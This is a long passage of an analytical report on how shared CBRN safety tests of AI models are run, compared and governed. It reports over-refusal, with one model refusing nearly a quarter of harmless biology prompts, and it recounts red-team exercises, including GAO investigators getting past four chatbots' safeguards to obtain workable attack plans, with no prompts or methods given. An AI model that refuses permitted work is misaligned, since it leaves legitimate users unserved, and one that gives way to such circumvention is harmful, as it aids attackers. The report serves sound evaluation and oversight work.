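For CBRN tests, even ten failures could be too many to give the developer, since each might contain a correct answer to a dangerous question. The tester could instead describe the type of failure and write new, less sensitive examples of it. NNSA did something similar when it corrected Anthropic's labels without explaining the physics. The new examples would be less precise, so the developer might need more attempts to fix the fault.

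The two sides should settle all this before the test, when they agree on who will receive the results. They also need to agree on what to do if the model turns out to be much more dangerous than expected. Only the tester would know at that point, and a confidentiality agreement should not stop it from warning the developer immediately.

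## Running the same test on many models and comparing the results

Even if a test never leaks, its scores may not be comparable. SecureBio ran *BioTIER*, its test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, on four leading models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. This table shows the percentage of the 398 dangerous prompts that each model refused.

| Model | May | 2 July | Change in points |
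|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 | −12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 | −15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 | +28 |

Gemini rose from last place to second within weeks, though its name did not change. The model itself made all the refusals in May, but by July nearly all came from a filter in the API, the connection that outside software uses to reach the model. Comparing Gemini's May score with Grok's July score would therefore suggest that Grok refused more dangerous prompts, although it refused fewer than Gemini on 2 July.

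### What to fix and what to record

NTI describes a result as the performance of a particular system under a particular procedure, and changing either can change the score. To compare models, testers should hold the following constant, or at least record them.

| Item | What to fix or record | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, provider and date | The provider changes a filter or runs a compressed copy |
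| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | "Be brief" lowers one model's score for completeness |
| Reasoning effort | The setting and any limit on length | One model gets longer to think |
| Tools | Web search, software and the program that connects them | One model looks up what another has to remember |
| Safeguards | Which are on, and any attempts to get round them | Refusals look like ignorance |
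| Attempts | Number per probe and the rule for combining them | More attempts give a model more chances to fail |
| Grader | Person or model, version and rubric | A change of grader looks like a change of model |
| Baseline | Who took the test, in what form and with what tools | The people and the model took different tests |

Safeguards make capabilities especially hard to evaluate. One unreleased model matched the leading models at a protein-design task only after SecureBio corrected for differences in their refusal rates, and the model refused so often that SecureBio could analyse little else. SecureBio generally tests a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and also asks the developer for a version without safety filters or safety training.

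The format of the questions also matters. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe how OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on a virology exam that asked for one correct option per question. Both scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better than o1. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to pick every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Some of the questions also differed between the versions, but the easier format probably hid a real improvement.

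### The same prompt or the best prompt?

A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so giving every model identical prompts can make a comparison unfair. Suppose two bakery chatbots take a test on failed loaves. With identical prompts, the first scores 70% and the second 55%. When testers write the best prompt they can for each, the scores are 72% and 74%. A casual user would get the results seen with identical prompts, but a determined user could get those seen with tailored ones.

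The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on what they want to learn. For a CBRN capability evaluation, the score a model gets with prompts and settings tailored to it is usually more important than its score under standardised ones, because the adversary in most threat models won't give up after one badly worded question. A shared test could report both scores. The testers would also need to spend similar effort on each model, or the ranking would partly reflect differences in effort.

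Tailoring prompts to a chatbot can inflate its score. Suppose its true score is 60% with any of 20 prompts, and testers try each prompt on the same 100 questions. If luck varies independently from prompt to prompt, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 69% by chance. Testers who report that score will overstate the chatbot's ability.

To avoid this, the network tells evaluators to tune their prompts on one group of questions and calculate the final score on another. It calls failing to separate the two groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for exploring, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. For a set of 600 expensive CBRN probes, that would leave only about 120 to 180 for the final score, though the network says the percentages are rough and the absolute number of questions matters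 more. Testers could also tune on harmless questions from a neighbouring field and save every hazardous one for the final test, but a prompt that works well on harmless questions may still provoke refusals on hazardous ones.

### Is a three-point difference real?

Suppose two models each answer 600 probes. Model A gives forbidden help on 72 of them, a failure rate of 12%, and model B on 90, or 15%. If testers treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points, is:

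3 ± 1.96 × √(12 × 88 / 600 + 15 × 85 / 600) ≈ 3 ± 3.9

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about −0.9 to 6.9 points. Because that range includes zero, the models may be equally safe. With 150 probes, the margin of error would be almost 8 points either way.

But these aren't independent samples, because both models answered the same probes. Suppose the results match up like this.

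| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 60 | 12 |
| **A passes** | 30 | 498 |

The models behave differently on only 42 probes, and B does worse on 30 of those. Some probes are simply harder to resist than others, and a comparison probe by probe removes that source of variation:

3 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(42 − 18² / 600) / 600 ≈ 3 ± 2.1

The interval now runs from about 0.9 to 5.1 points, so B is probably worse. The testers got this interval without writing more probes or running more tests, by keeping the result for each probe instead of the totals.

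Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same probes. If their failures were unrelated, they would both fail on about 11 probes instead of 60, and the interval would be as wide as before. *BioTIER* found plenty of overlap, since the more cautious models tended to refuse nearly everything the less cautious ones refused, and more. Two of the Grok models were exceptions and refused a noticeably different set.

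Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in NIST report AI 800-3, extend this idea to many models at once. Their statistical method estimates both how difficult each question is and how well each model does. They illustrate it with 22 models and three general benchmarks, and report that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. The method should suit a shared test set, where every model gets the same questions.

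Comparing many models also makes some of them look different by chance. A table of 30 models, about as many as were tested on DualChem, contains 435 pairs. If all 30 were equally safe, about 22 pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level. Testers can require stronger evidence for each pair or decide beforehand which comparisons they care about.

### One attempt or two hundred

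A person who gets a refusal can ask again, and repeated attempts at one probe add up in the same way as the extra conversations in ARES. With a 1% chance of forbidden help per attempt, and independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 200 is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Two laboratories could truthfully report failure rates of 1% and 87% for the same model if they made different numbers of attempts, so each result has to include the number of attempts.

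An average over many attempts can hide an important difference between models. Suppose one model always fails on 1% of the probes and never on the rest, while another fails 1% of the time on every probe. Both average 1%, but after 200 attempts at each probe, the first has still failed on only 1% of them, while the second has failed at least once on about 87%. The first model's developer can look for the fault in a handful of subjects, whereas the second model has a small weakness everywhere, which an adversary who keeps trying can exploit.

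Testers should repeat each probe and publish the rule for combining the results, because the rule can change the findings. *BioTIER* ran every probe ten times. All 52 models refused the same ten of the 398 dangerous prompts if refusing at least seven times out of ten counts as a refusal, but only four if they have to refuse every time. The stricter rule is better for judging whether a determined person could get an answer, while the average across runs is better for judging what usually happens.

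Repetition gets expensive quickly. With 600 probes, 200 attempts and 30 models, somebody would have to mark 3.6 million answers.

### Checking the automatic grader

Testers therefore use a language model as the grader and have experts check its verdicts. The international network recommends comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. The experts should mark the sample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the testers should count how often the grader was too lenient and how often it was too harsh. They should also check whether it is more lenient with some developers' models than with others, since this would distort the ranking.

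Small errors matter most for the safest models. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, the grader will report:

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

The grader is right about 98% of the time, but for a model that rarely fails, it reports nearly three times the true failure rate. For a model that fails 15% of the time, it reports 15.2%, which is close enough for most purposes.

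A simple random sample is a poor way to find these errors, because 200 answers from the safer model would contain only about two real failures. The experts could instead check many of the answers the grader flagged and a random selection of those it passed, then weight the results to match the whole set. The network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human verdicts to correct an estimate from a much larger set of automatic ones.

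*BioTIER* grades answers with a jury of three small models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and takes the majority verdict. All three agreed on about 96% of the answers, and SecureBio says a comparison with human graders gave a similar result. Using models from three companies should reduce bias towards any one company's models, but all three can make the same mistake, so the comparison with human graders is better evidence that the grading is accurate.

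The rubric also affects what a failure means. Under *BioTIER*'s rules, a model fails if it supplies the substance of what the user asked for, even with warnings attached. Accuracy doesn't matter, so a weak model that confidently gives wrong instructions fails just as a strong model that gives correct ones does. A model that returns neither an answer nor readable reasoning is counted as refusing. A technical fault could therefore make a model look safer, although the software retries failed requests.

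### Refusals of harmless questions

Testers need to publish how often each model refuses harmless questions alongside its failure rate, because a model that refuses everything never gives forbidden help. In *BioTIER*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the 144 harmless ones, the worst result. A ranking by failure rate alone would put it first without showing how often it fails to answer biologists' harmless questions.

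Testers shouldn't merge the two numbers into one score either. Across all 542 prompts, a model that refused everything would be right on 73%, while one that refused half the dangerous prompts and answered every harmless one would be right on only 63%. The first model would be useless but score higher, because the set contains more dangerous prompts than harmless ones.

Ten of the 24 harmless themes deal with subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety, and Sonnet's mistaken refusals were concentrated there. These prompts aren't typical of what biologists ask, so Sonnet's result doesn't mean that it refuses a quarter of ordinary biology questions. A model can also refuse more of the dangerous prompts without becoming less useful. When Gemini's refusals rose by 28 points between May and July, its score on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two.

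### What the official guidance leaves out

The international network published its guidance, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the document is the closest thing to an international standard for running these tests. It mainly covers capability evaluations that a computer can score.

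The guidance expressly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming, including automated refusal tests, so it would not cover *BioTIER*. It also leaves out uplift studies, tests of AI agents, and advice on writing new tests or interpreting results. Much of it would still be useful for adversarial probes, especially the parts on recording settings and checking graders. But two laboratories could follow it and still disagree about how hard to attack a model's safeguards, how many attempts to allow, or whether a partial answer counts as a failure.

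The network built on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers the same kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026 and said the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. In July, the network's document still cited AI 800-2 as a draft.

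In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on another draft, AI 200-2. The American National Standards Institute, in its notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), says the draft helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That approach is close to the opposite of a shared test set, though it may suit a bank or a hospital.

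NIST also has a new voluntary programme that scores models on blind test data, which is closer to centralised testing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the programme is starting with only a few datasets and tasks, and that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results. None of these is a standard for adversarial CBRN probes.

### A common standard for safeguards

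The most direct attempt to fill that gap is *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti, makes seven recommendations under four principles.

Two recommendations are meant to make companies' results comparable. The first is that developers report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with the rate of mistaken refusals. The second is that they report, in a standard way, how easily someone can get round a model's safeguards and what the model can do once someone has. The breakdown by category is useful because a good average can hide a category in which a model nearly always fails.

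The second principle is that developers should report results separately for each major way they offer a model. For example, a single result for the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would mislead customers of at least one of them.

GovAI makes two more recommendations. The first is that developers say in advance how their safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker, even if it stays within the same danger tier. Under Anthropic's thresholds, for instance, a model could improve a great deal after reaching CB-1 without reaching CB-2. The second is that developers explain how they reassess their safeguards when new evidence arrives.

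The last two protect legitimate science. Developers would give vetted researchers access to more capable models with fewer restrictions, and add other oversight to compensate.

GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, its access controls and the monitoring of its users. This would improve on current tests, which mostly examine safeguards on the model itself. A single level would also be easy for a regulator or customer to understand.

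The difficulty is that nobody can work out how well a combination of safeguards performs from separate scores. Suppose a filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, and the model behind it refuses 90% when tested alone. If the two make unrelated mistakes, 1% of requests will get through:

10% × 10% = 1%

If the wording that gets past the filter also works on the model, up to 10% of attacks will succeed. Scoring the filter and the model separately would give both cases the same level, although one can let ten times as many attacks through. Testers have to attack the whole system to find out which case applies.

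A level can also hide where a weakness lies. A company with excellent refusals but poor monitoring would be more exposed to a skilled attacker who finds a way past the refusals, while a company with the reverse would be more exposed to a beginner who needs only one answer and never comes back. GovAI partly allows for this by proposing to judge whether safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker. It calls the framework preliminary, and the report has had extensive feedback but no formal peer review. For now, developers would do better to publish the separate results, with any overall level beside them as a summary.

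### What developers disclose

Most readers learn about these tests from the report a developer publishes with a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write STREAM, the reporting standard that contains the $15,000 threat model. STREAM has 28 criteria, or 23 if each set of alternatives, such as human and automatic grading, counts as one. They cover the threat, the test and its grading, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline, and how the developer reached its conclusion. STREAM applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, so it too leaves out red-teaming.

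Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM's 23 criteria. Sixteen criteria were met at least partly in at least one report, and eight were met fully. Individual tests met a smaller share. Counting partial credit, OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met five of 19.

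No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Each report also lacked information that another included. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

Leaving out a human baseline can change how alarming a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini outscored experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison needs care because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

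The three companies were among the most open at the time, and their reports came out before STREAM did, so it would be unfair to blame them for missing its criteria. Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, so they have an interest in its success. But two of them independently assessed most of the tests, all three of them discussed every judgement, and they invited the companies to object before publication.

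Reporting has probably improved since then, but there is little evidence. Reed and colleagues say only that their overall impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 supports this, since it is open about refusals and experts who disagreed. But developers still seem to leave out what would have changed their conclusions, judging by Mowshowitz's complaint about the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2.

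## What shared testing finds that one organisation misses

Shared testing might expose faults that a developer's own tests miss, for two separate reasons. If every model gets the same probes, testers should be able to see differences between developers, weaknesses that many models share, and safeguards that get worse over time. Outside testers may also find faults that take specialist knowledge to spot, or that the developer has a reason to overlook. Much of the evidence people cite for shared testing comes from exercises that used common probes or outside testers, but not both.

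### Differences between developers

In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) gave ten models the same CBRN prompts and reported overall failure rates from 13% to 94%, though all the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security.

A gap that wide is unlikely to be a fluke, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The abstract gives the range as 2% to 96%, apparently using the extreme results for particular kinds of prompt instead of each model's average. The raters also counted an answer as a failure if the model only repeated harmful content from the prompt, which gives the user nothing new. The worst performer was a small, cheap model that may often have given wrong answers, but the raters didn't score accuracy. The paper also misattributes the WMDP benchmark, which lowers confidence in its other details.

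SecureBio's *BioTIER* is better evidence because it also includes harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 52% of the dangerous ones in July. Without seeing a competitor's 95%, a company with that result might think it was close to the best possible.

Governments have found differences between models too, but the public rarely sees the results. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the US National Security Agency secretly reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others, including Claude. This reportedly deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The account relies on unnamed sources, and "security concerns" could mean many things besides help with weapons.

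### Weaknesses that models have in common

Eight of the ten models that Kumar and colleagues tested failed on more than 70% of the requests in one category. The ten models came from only five companies, and four of the models were OpenAI's, so the eight that failed could represent as few as three companies. Models from one company probably share training data and safety methods, so they are likely to share faults. The result is therefore weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than eight independent failures would be.

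Similarly, a test of ten chatbots covered fewer than ten independent attempts at safety, because some of the products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, have run on another company's models. *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran the test with CNN in late 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 violent scenarios, none of them CBRN. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help.

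It is still useful to know that a weakness is widespread. A developer testing alone will naturally look for the cause of a fault in its own work. If most of its competitors have the same fault, the cause is more likely to be a method they all use, and it makes sense for them to look for a remedy together. DualChem found that models' judgements of risk had no apparent effect on whether they answered, which may be a fault of this kind.

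### Safeguards that get worse

There is less evidence that shared tests detect weakening safeguards. In the clearest case, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 refused less often on *BioTIER* in July than in May, but OpenAI and Grok's developer could have discovered this by rerunning their own tests.

However, a shared set adds a control. If all four models' scores had dropped by similar amounts, the most likely cause would have been a change in SecureBio's software or grading. But Claude's score stayed level and Gemini's rose, so the two models that dropped, or their filters, had probably changed. The scores don't show whether the developers of those two models knew about the drop. Either developer could have loosened its safeguards deliberately, to stop its model from refusing legitimate questions.

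### The Government Accountability Office's test

One of the most widely reported outside tests of 2026 shows how much outsiders can learn without a common set of probes, though it was not about CBRN weapons. Senator Maggie Hassan asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates issues for the US Congress, to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, describes covert tests in spring 2026 of four of the most used platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

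GAO chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Every platform's safeguards reacted in some way, such as refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them each time and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO has withheld its prompts and methods, and doesn't say which platform produced which result.

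GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, says in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that the commander confirmed the device would detonate. GAO judged the plans "largely viable", though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date when the expected event wasn't taking place. GAO modified some checks for safety and didn't test every instruction.

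It is hard to tell how much of the planning the platforms did. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. GAO replied that its methodology section had more on this, and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack. That may well be true, but a plan that is mostly ChatGPT's work is much more worrying than one to which it contributed little.

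Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline and so couldn't measure uplift (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026). GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Yet its summary says that the platforms produced viable plans in hours "rather than weeks or months". GAO also says the information wasn't new, so the speed gain it didn't measure may be most of what the platforms added.

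GAO's test can't rank the platforms. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and that its results don't support comparisons. GAO tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios, and the published details don't identify the exact systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, but "the GPT-5 series" covers several models. The type of account may also affect the results. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones.

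All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. GAO's test still showed that a few determined people could get past the safeguards of four leading platforms in the same season. A developer could privately learn this about its own product but would have little reason to announce it.

Because the testing was covert, GAO could also see what happened after the conversations, which a list of prompts can't show. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether they did so as a safety measure or by mistake.

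### Faults that developers repaired

The companies wanted more detail than GAO had published. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asks for anything further GAO can share, so that it can reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. An outside test may embarrass a developer without helping it fix the problem if the testers can't tell it how they succeeded.

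Government institutes that work with developers can share such details privately. OpenAI said in September 2025 that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing its filters or policy enforcement. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attack using them worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. These were computer security flaws, but they illustrate the value of outside specialists because finding the attack took knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI agents.

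Anthropic published a similar account the same month. The two institutes had tested prototypes of the classifiers that screen Claude's conversations for dangerous content, especially content about CBRN weapons. One weakness they found led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching it alone would have left others of the same type.

The institutes had much better access than an ordinary user. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, while GAO's investigators had only public accounts. Testing for nuclear misuse relies most on outside expertise, because so much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified.

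These are the best documented examples of outside tests leading to repairs, but both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. Neither account includes how many of the faults the company's own staff had already found. It is also unclear whether the companies would have missed the other faults or found them later themselves.

### Faults a developer might prefer not to find

It is harder to prove that developers overlook faults because it suits them. An earlier GAO briefing argues in general terms that developers' incentives favour performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use. This is plausible, but outsiders could not easily tell a company that missed a fault through carelessness from one that avoided looking for it.

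One way round the problem is to let a competitor do the testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when each ran its own tests on the other's models. Liberal.gr's *Το ChatGPT πρόσφερε συνταγές για βόμβες και συμβουλές για hacking*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave detailed instructions on explosives and biological weapons. Anthropic said some of the behaviour it saw in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o was worrying. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, released after the tests, was significantly better at resisting malicious requests.

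The companies had relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for this exercise, so the public wouldn't necessarily have received the same answers. A competitor has a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them. Nothing in the published account shows that OpenAI had known about these faults and ignored them, and the exercise is weak evidence about anyone's motives. It is good evidence that two companies can test each other without a central body.

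### Outside testers or common probes?

The next table separates independence from standardisation for four of the exercises.

| Exercise | Did outsiders run it? | Did every model get the same probes? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, when developers run it themselves | No | Yes | A rough comparison of knowledge |
| GAO's covert test | Yes | No | Proof that investigators could get past four sets of safeguards |
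| The institutes' work reported in 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Faults that developers repaired |
| *BioTIER* | Yes | Yes | Differences between models and changes over time |

On this evidence, most of the documented repairs came from independent testing and did not require a common set of probes. Standardised testing has mostly produced comparisons between models, though these may also lead to repairs because companies don't want to rank last. Gemini had the lowest refusal rate of the four models in May, and Google may have added its filter in response, or it may have planned the filter months earlier.

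A government that mainly wants developers to fix faults could therefore start by giving skilled outsiders good access and time, which is simpler than getting every company to agree on one test. To find out which products are falling behind, it needs to use the same probes on every product.

### How many faults are left?

None of these exercises shows how many faults everybody missed. Testers can estimate that number with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many already have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

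Suppose two teams separately test the bakers' chatbot that isn't supposed to rescue anyone's sourdough. The first team finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. Since the first team found 10 of the second team's 15 faults, it seems to be able to find about two-thirds of the faults that exist. If 20 is two-thirds of the total, the total is 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

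Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain unseen. With such small numbers, the estimated total of 30 could easily be off by six or seven, even if the method's assumptions hold.

The most important assumption is that one team's discoveries don't make the other's more or less likely. Shared training breaks it. Suppose the chatbot really has 30 faults, but both teams took the same course and look in the same places. They still find 20 and 15, but now have 13 in common:

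estimated total = 20 × 15 / 13 ≈ 23

They have found 22 different faults and conclude that about one is left, when there are really eight.

Shared probes can make the estimate even less accurate, with no sign of the error in the counts. Suppose the chatbot has 60 faults and the teams use the same collection of probes, which can reveal only 30 of them. If the teams search those 30 independently, they can again find 20 and 15, with 10 in common. The calculation covers only the faults that the probes can reveal, so it still gives an estimate of 30 faults in total and five unseen, when 35 are actually unseen.

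Teams will also underestimate the total if some faults are much easier to find than others, because both will find the easy ones. They will overestimate it if they divide up the work. If one team tests questions about yeast and the other tests questions about ovens, they may have only two faults in common, which would give an absurdly high estimate of 150.

Standardisation, which makes models easier to compare, makes it harder to estimate what the testers have missed. A sensible programme would run the same probes on every model and pay at least two teams with different backgrounds to search for failures without seeing the probes or each other's results. It would need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same fault, since merging or splitting them changes the estimate. OpenAI and UK AISI could have made a rough estimate in 2025 if they had counted how many of the institute's findings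 OpenAI's staff had already made independently.

### Passing the test without fixing the fault

A developer that knows which prompts its model failed on may fix those failures and little else, even without meaning to cheat. After GAO's test, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that the newer model generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives, but that the GAO report includes no independent check of these results.

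The replay is encouraging, but it is an easier test than the original because it uses a fixed list of old requests. GAO's investigators could change their approach when ChatGPT refused. To test whether Astra is safer against determined people, investigators would have to start again and adapt to its answers.

A common set of single prompts, with each answer scored separately, might also miss dangerous information that is spread across several answers. OpenAI's review identified three responses that fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop, which is a failure rate of under 1% if all three were among the 325. The investigators still got information that GAO considered useful for an attack. Some of it may have come from answers that seemed harmless one at a time, although OpenAI's complaint about who contributed what makes this hard to judge.

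The danger of a common blind spot has to be weighed against the better quality of a joint test. Suppose five developers' models all have the same weakness, and each developer's own test has a 70% chance of revealing it. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one developer notices is:

1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%

A joint test with better experts might have a 90% chance of finding the weakness. Each developer would then be more likely to learn of it from its own results, but the chance that all five miss it would rise from about 0.2% with separate tests to 10%. Separate tests therefore make it more likely that at least one developer finds the weakness, but the others benefit only if that developer warns them. The best arrangement is probably to run a joint test as well as the separate ones, with an agreement to share warnings.

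### From written answers to the laboratory

A written test can't show whether a person could carry out the model's advice, no matter how many developers share the test. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

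These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so a different result for one person could have almost erased the difference. The 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from a drop of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though this could also be due to chance.

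The result still suggests that written tests can overstate how much a model helps novices. By spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already outscoring human experts on some written tests. If novices could easily use that expertise, the AI group should have done far better than the other group, but it didn't. The participants may have asked the wrong questions, misunderstood the answers or lacked the manual skill to follow them. A practised scientist might have gained more, and so might a novice with a model from late 2026.

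Developers have a strong reason to pool their money for trials like this one. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Few companies would want to pay for that by themselves every time they release a model. A newer laboratory study linked to the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, appears to have no published results yet, so the best laboratory evidence still concerns models that are more than a year old.

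## Who holds, runs and renews the tests

A shared test needs an owner to guard the probes, get developers to submit their models, decide how to respond to bad results, and pay experts to write new questions when the old ones stop being useful. Five kinds of organisation could do this, but each lacks something the job requires.

| Holder | Access to models | Secret expertise | Independence | Power to act on a result | Openness to scrutiny |
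|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government centre, such as CAISSI | Very good, but only by agreement | Yes | From developers, but not from politicians | Little of its own | Varies with the government |
| Regulator, such as the European Commission | Can demand it | Little | Good on paper | Strong | Courts can review its decisions, but its tests are private |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Only through its members | None | Weak | Persuasion | Publishes guidance |
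| Independent non-profit, such as SecureBio | Whatever developers allow | Little | Depends on who pays | None | Can publish, unless a contract forbids it |
| International network of institutes | Through its members | Members would hesitate to share it | From any single government | None | Publishes guidance |

### The American testing centre

CAISI has some of the best access to models of any outside tester. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers. By then the centre had completed more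 than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Officials from other agencies may join the evaluations and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. So people with secret knowledge of weapons could, in principle, put the same questions to five companies' models, which no private organisation could arrange. NIST doesn't say whether this has happened, or how many of the 40 evaluations concerned CBRN weapons.

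The centre can't order a developer to fix anything, and NIST describes the result of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements". The centre is also small, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. In April it hired and fired a director within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

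By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Scale AI announced the results of DualChem in October, but a company's announcement about its own test is a poor substitute for a government report. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The public can't judge how well the government does this if it publishes neither its analysis nor its decisions.

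### The secret review framework

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a White House scheme for reviewing new models that is separate from the shared CBRN tests. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and doesn't mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

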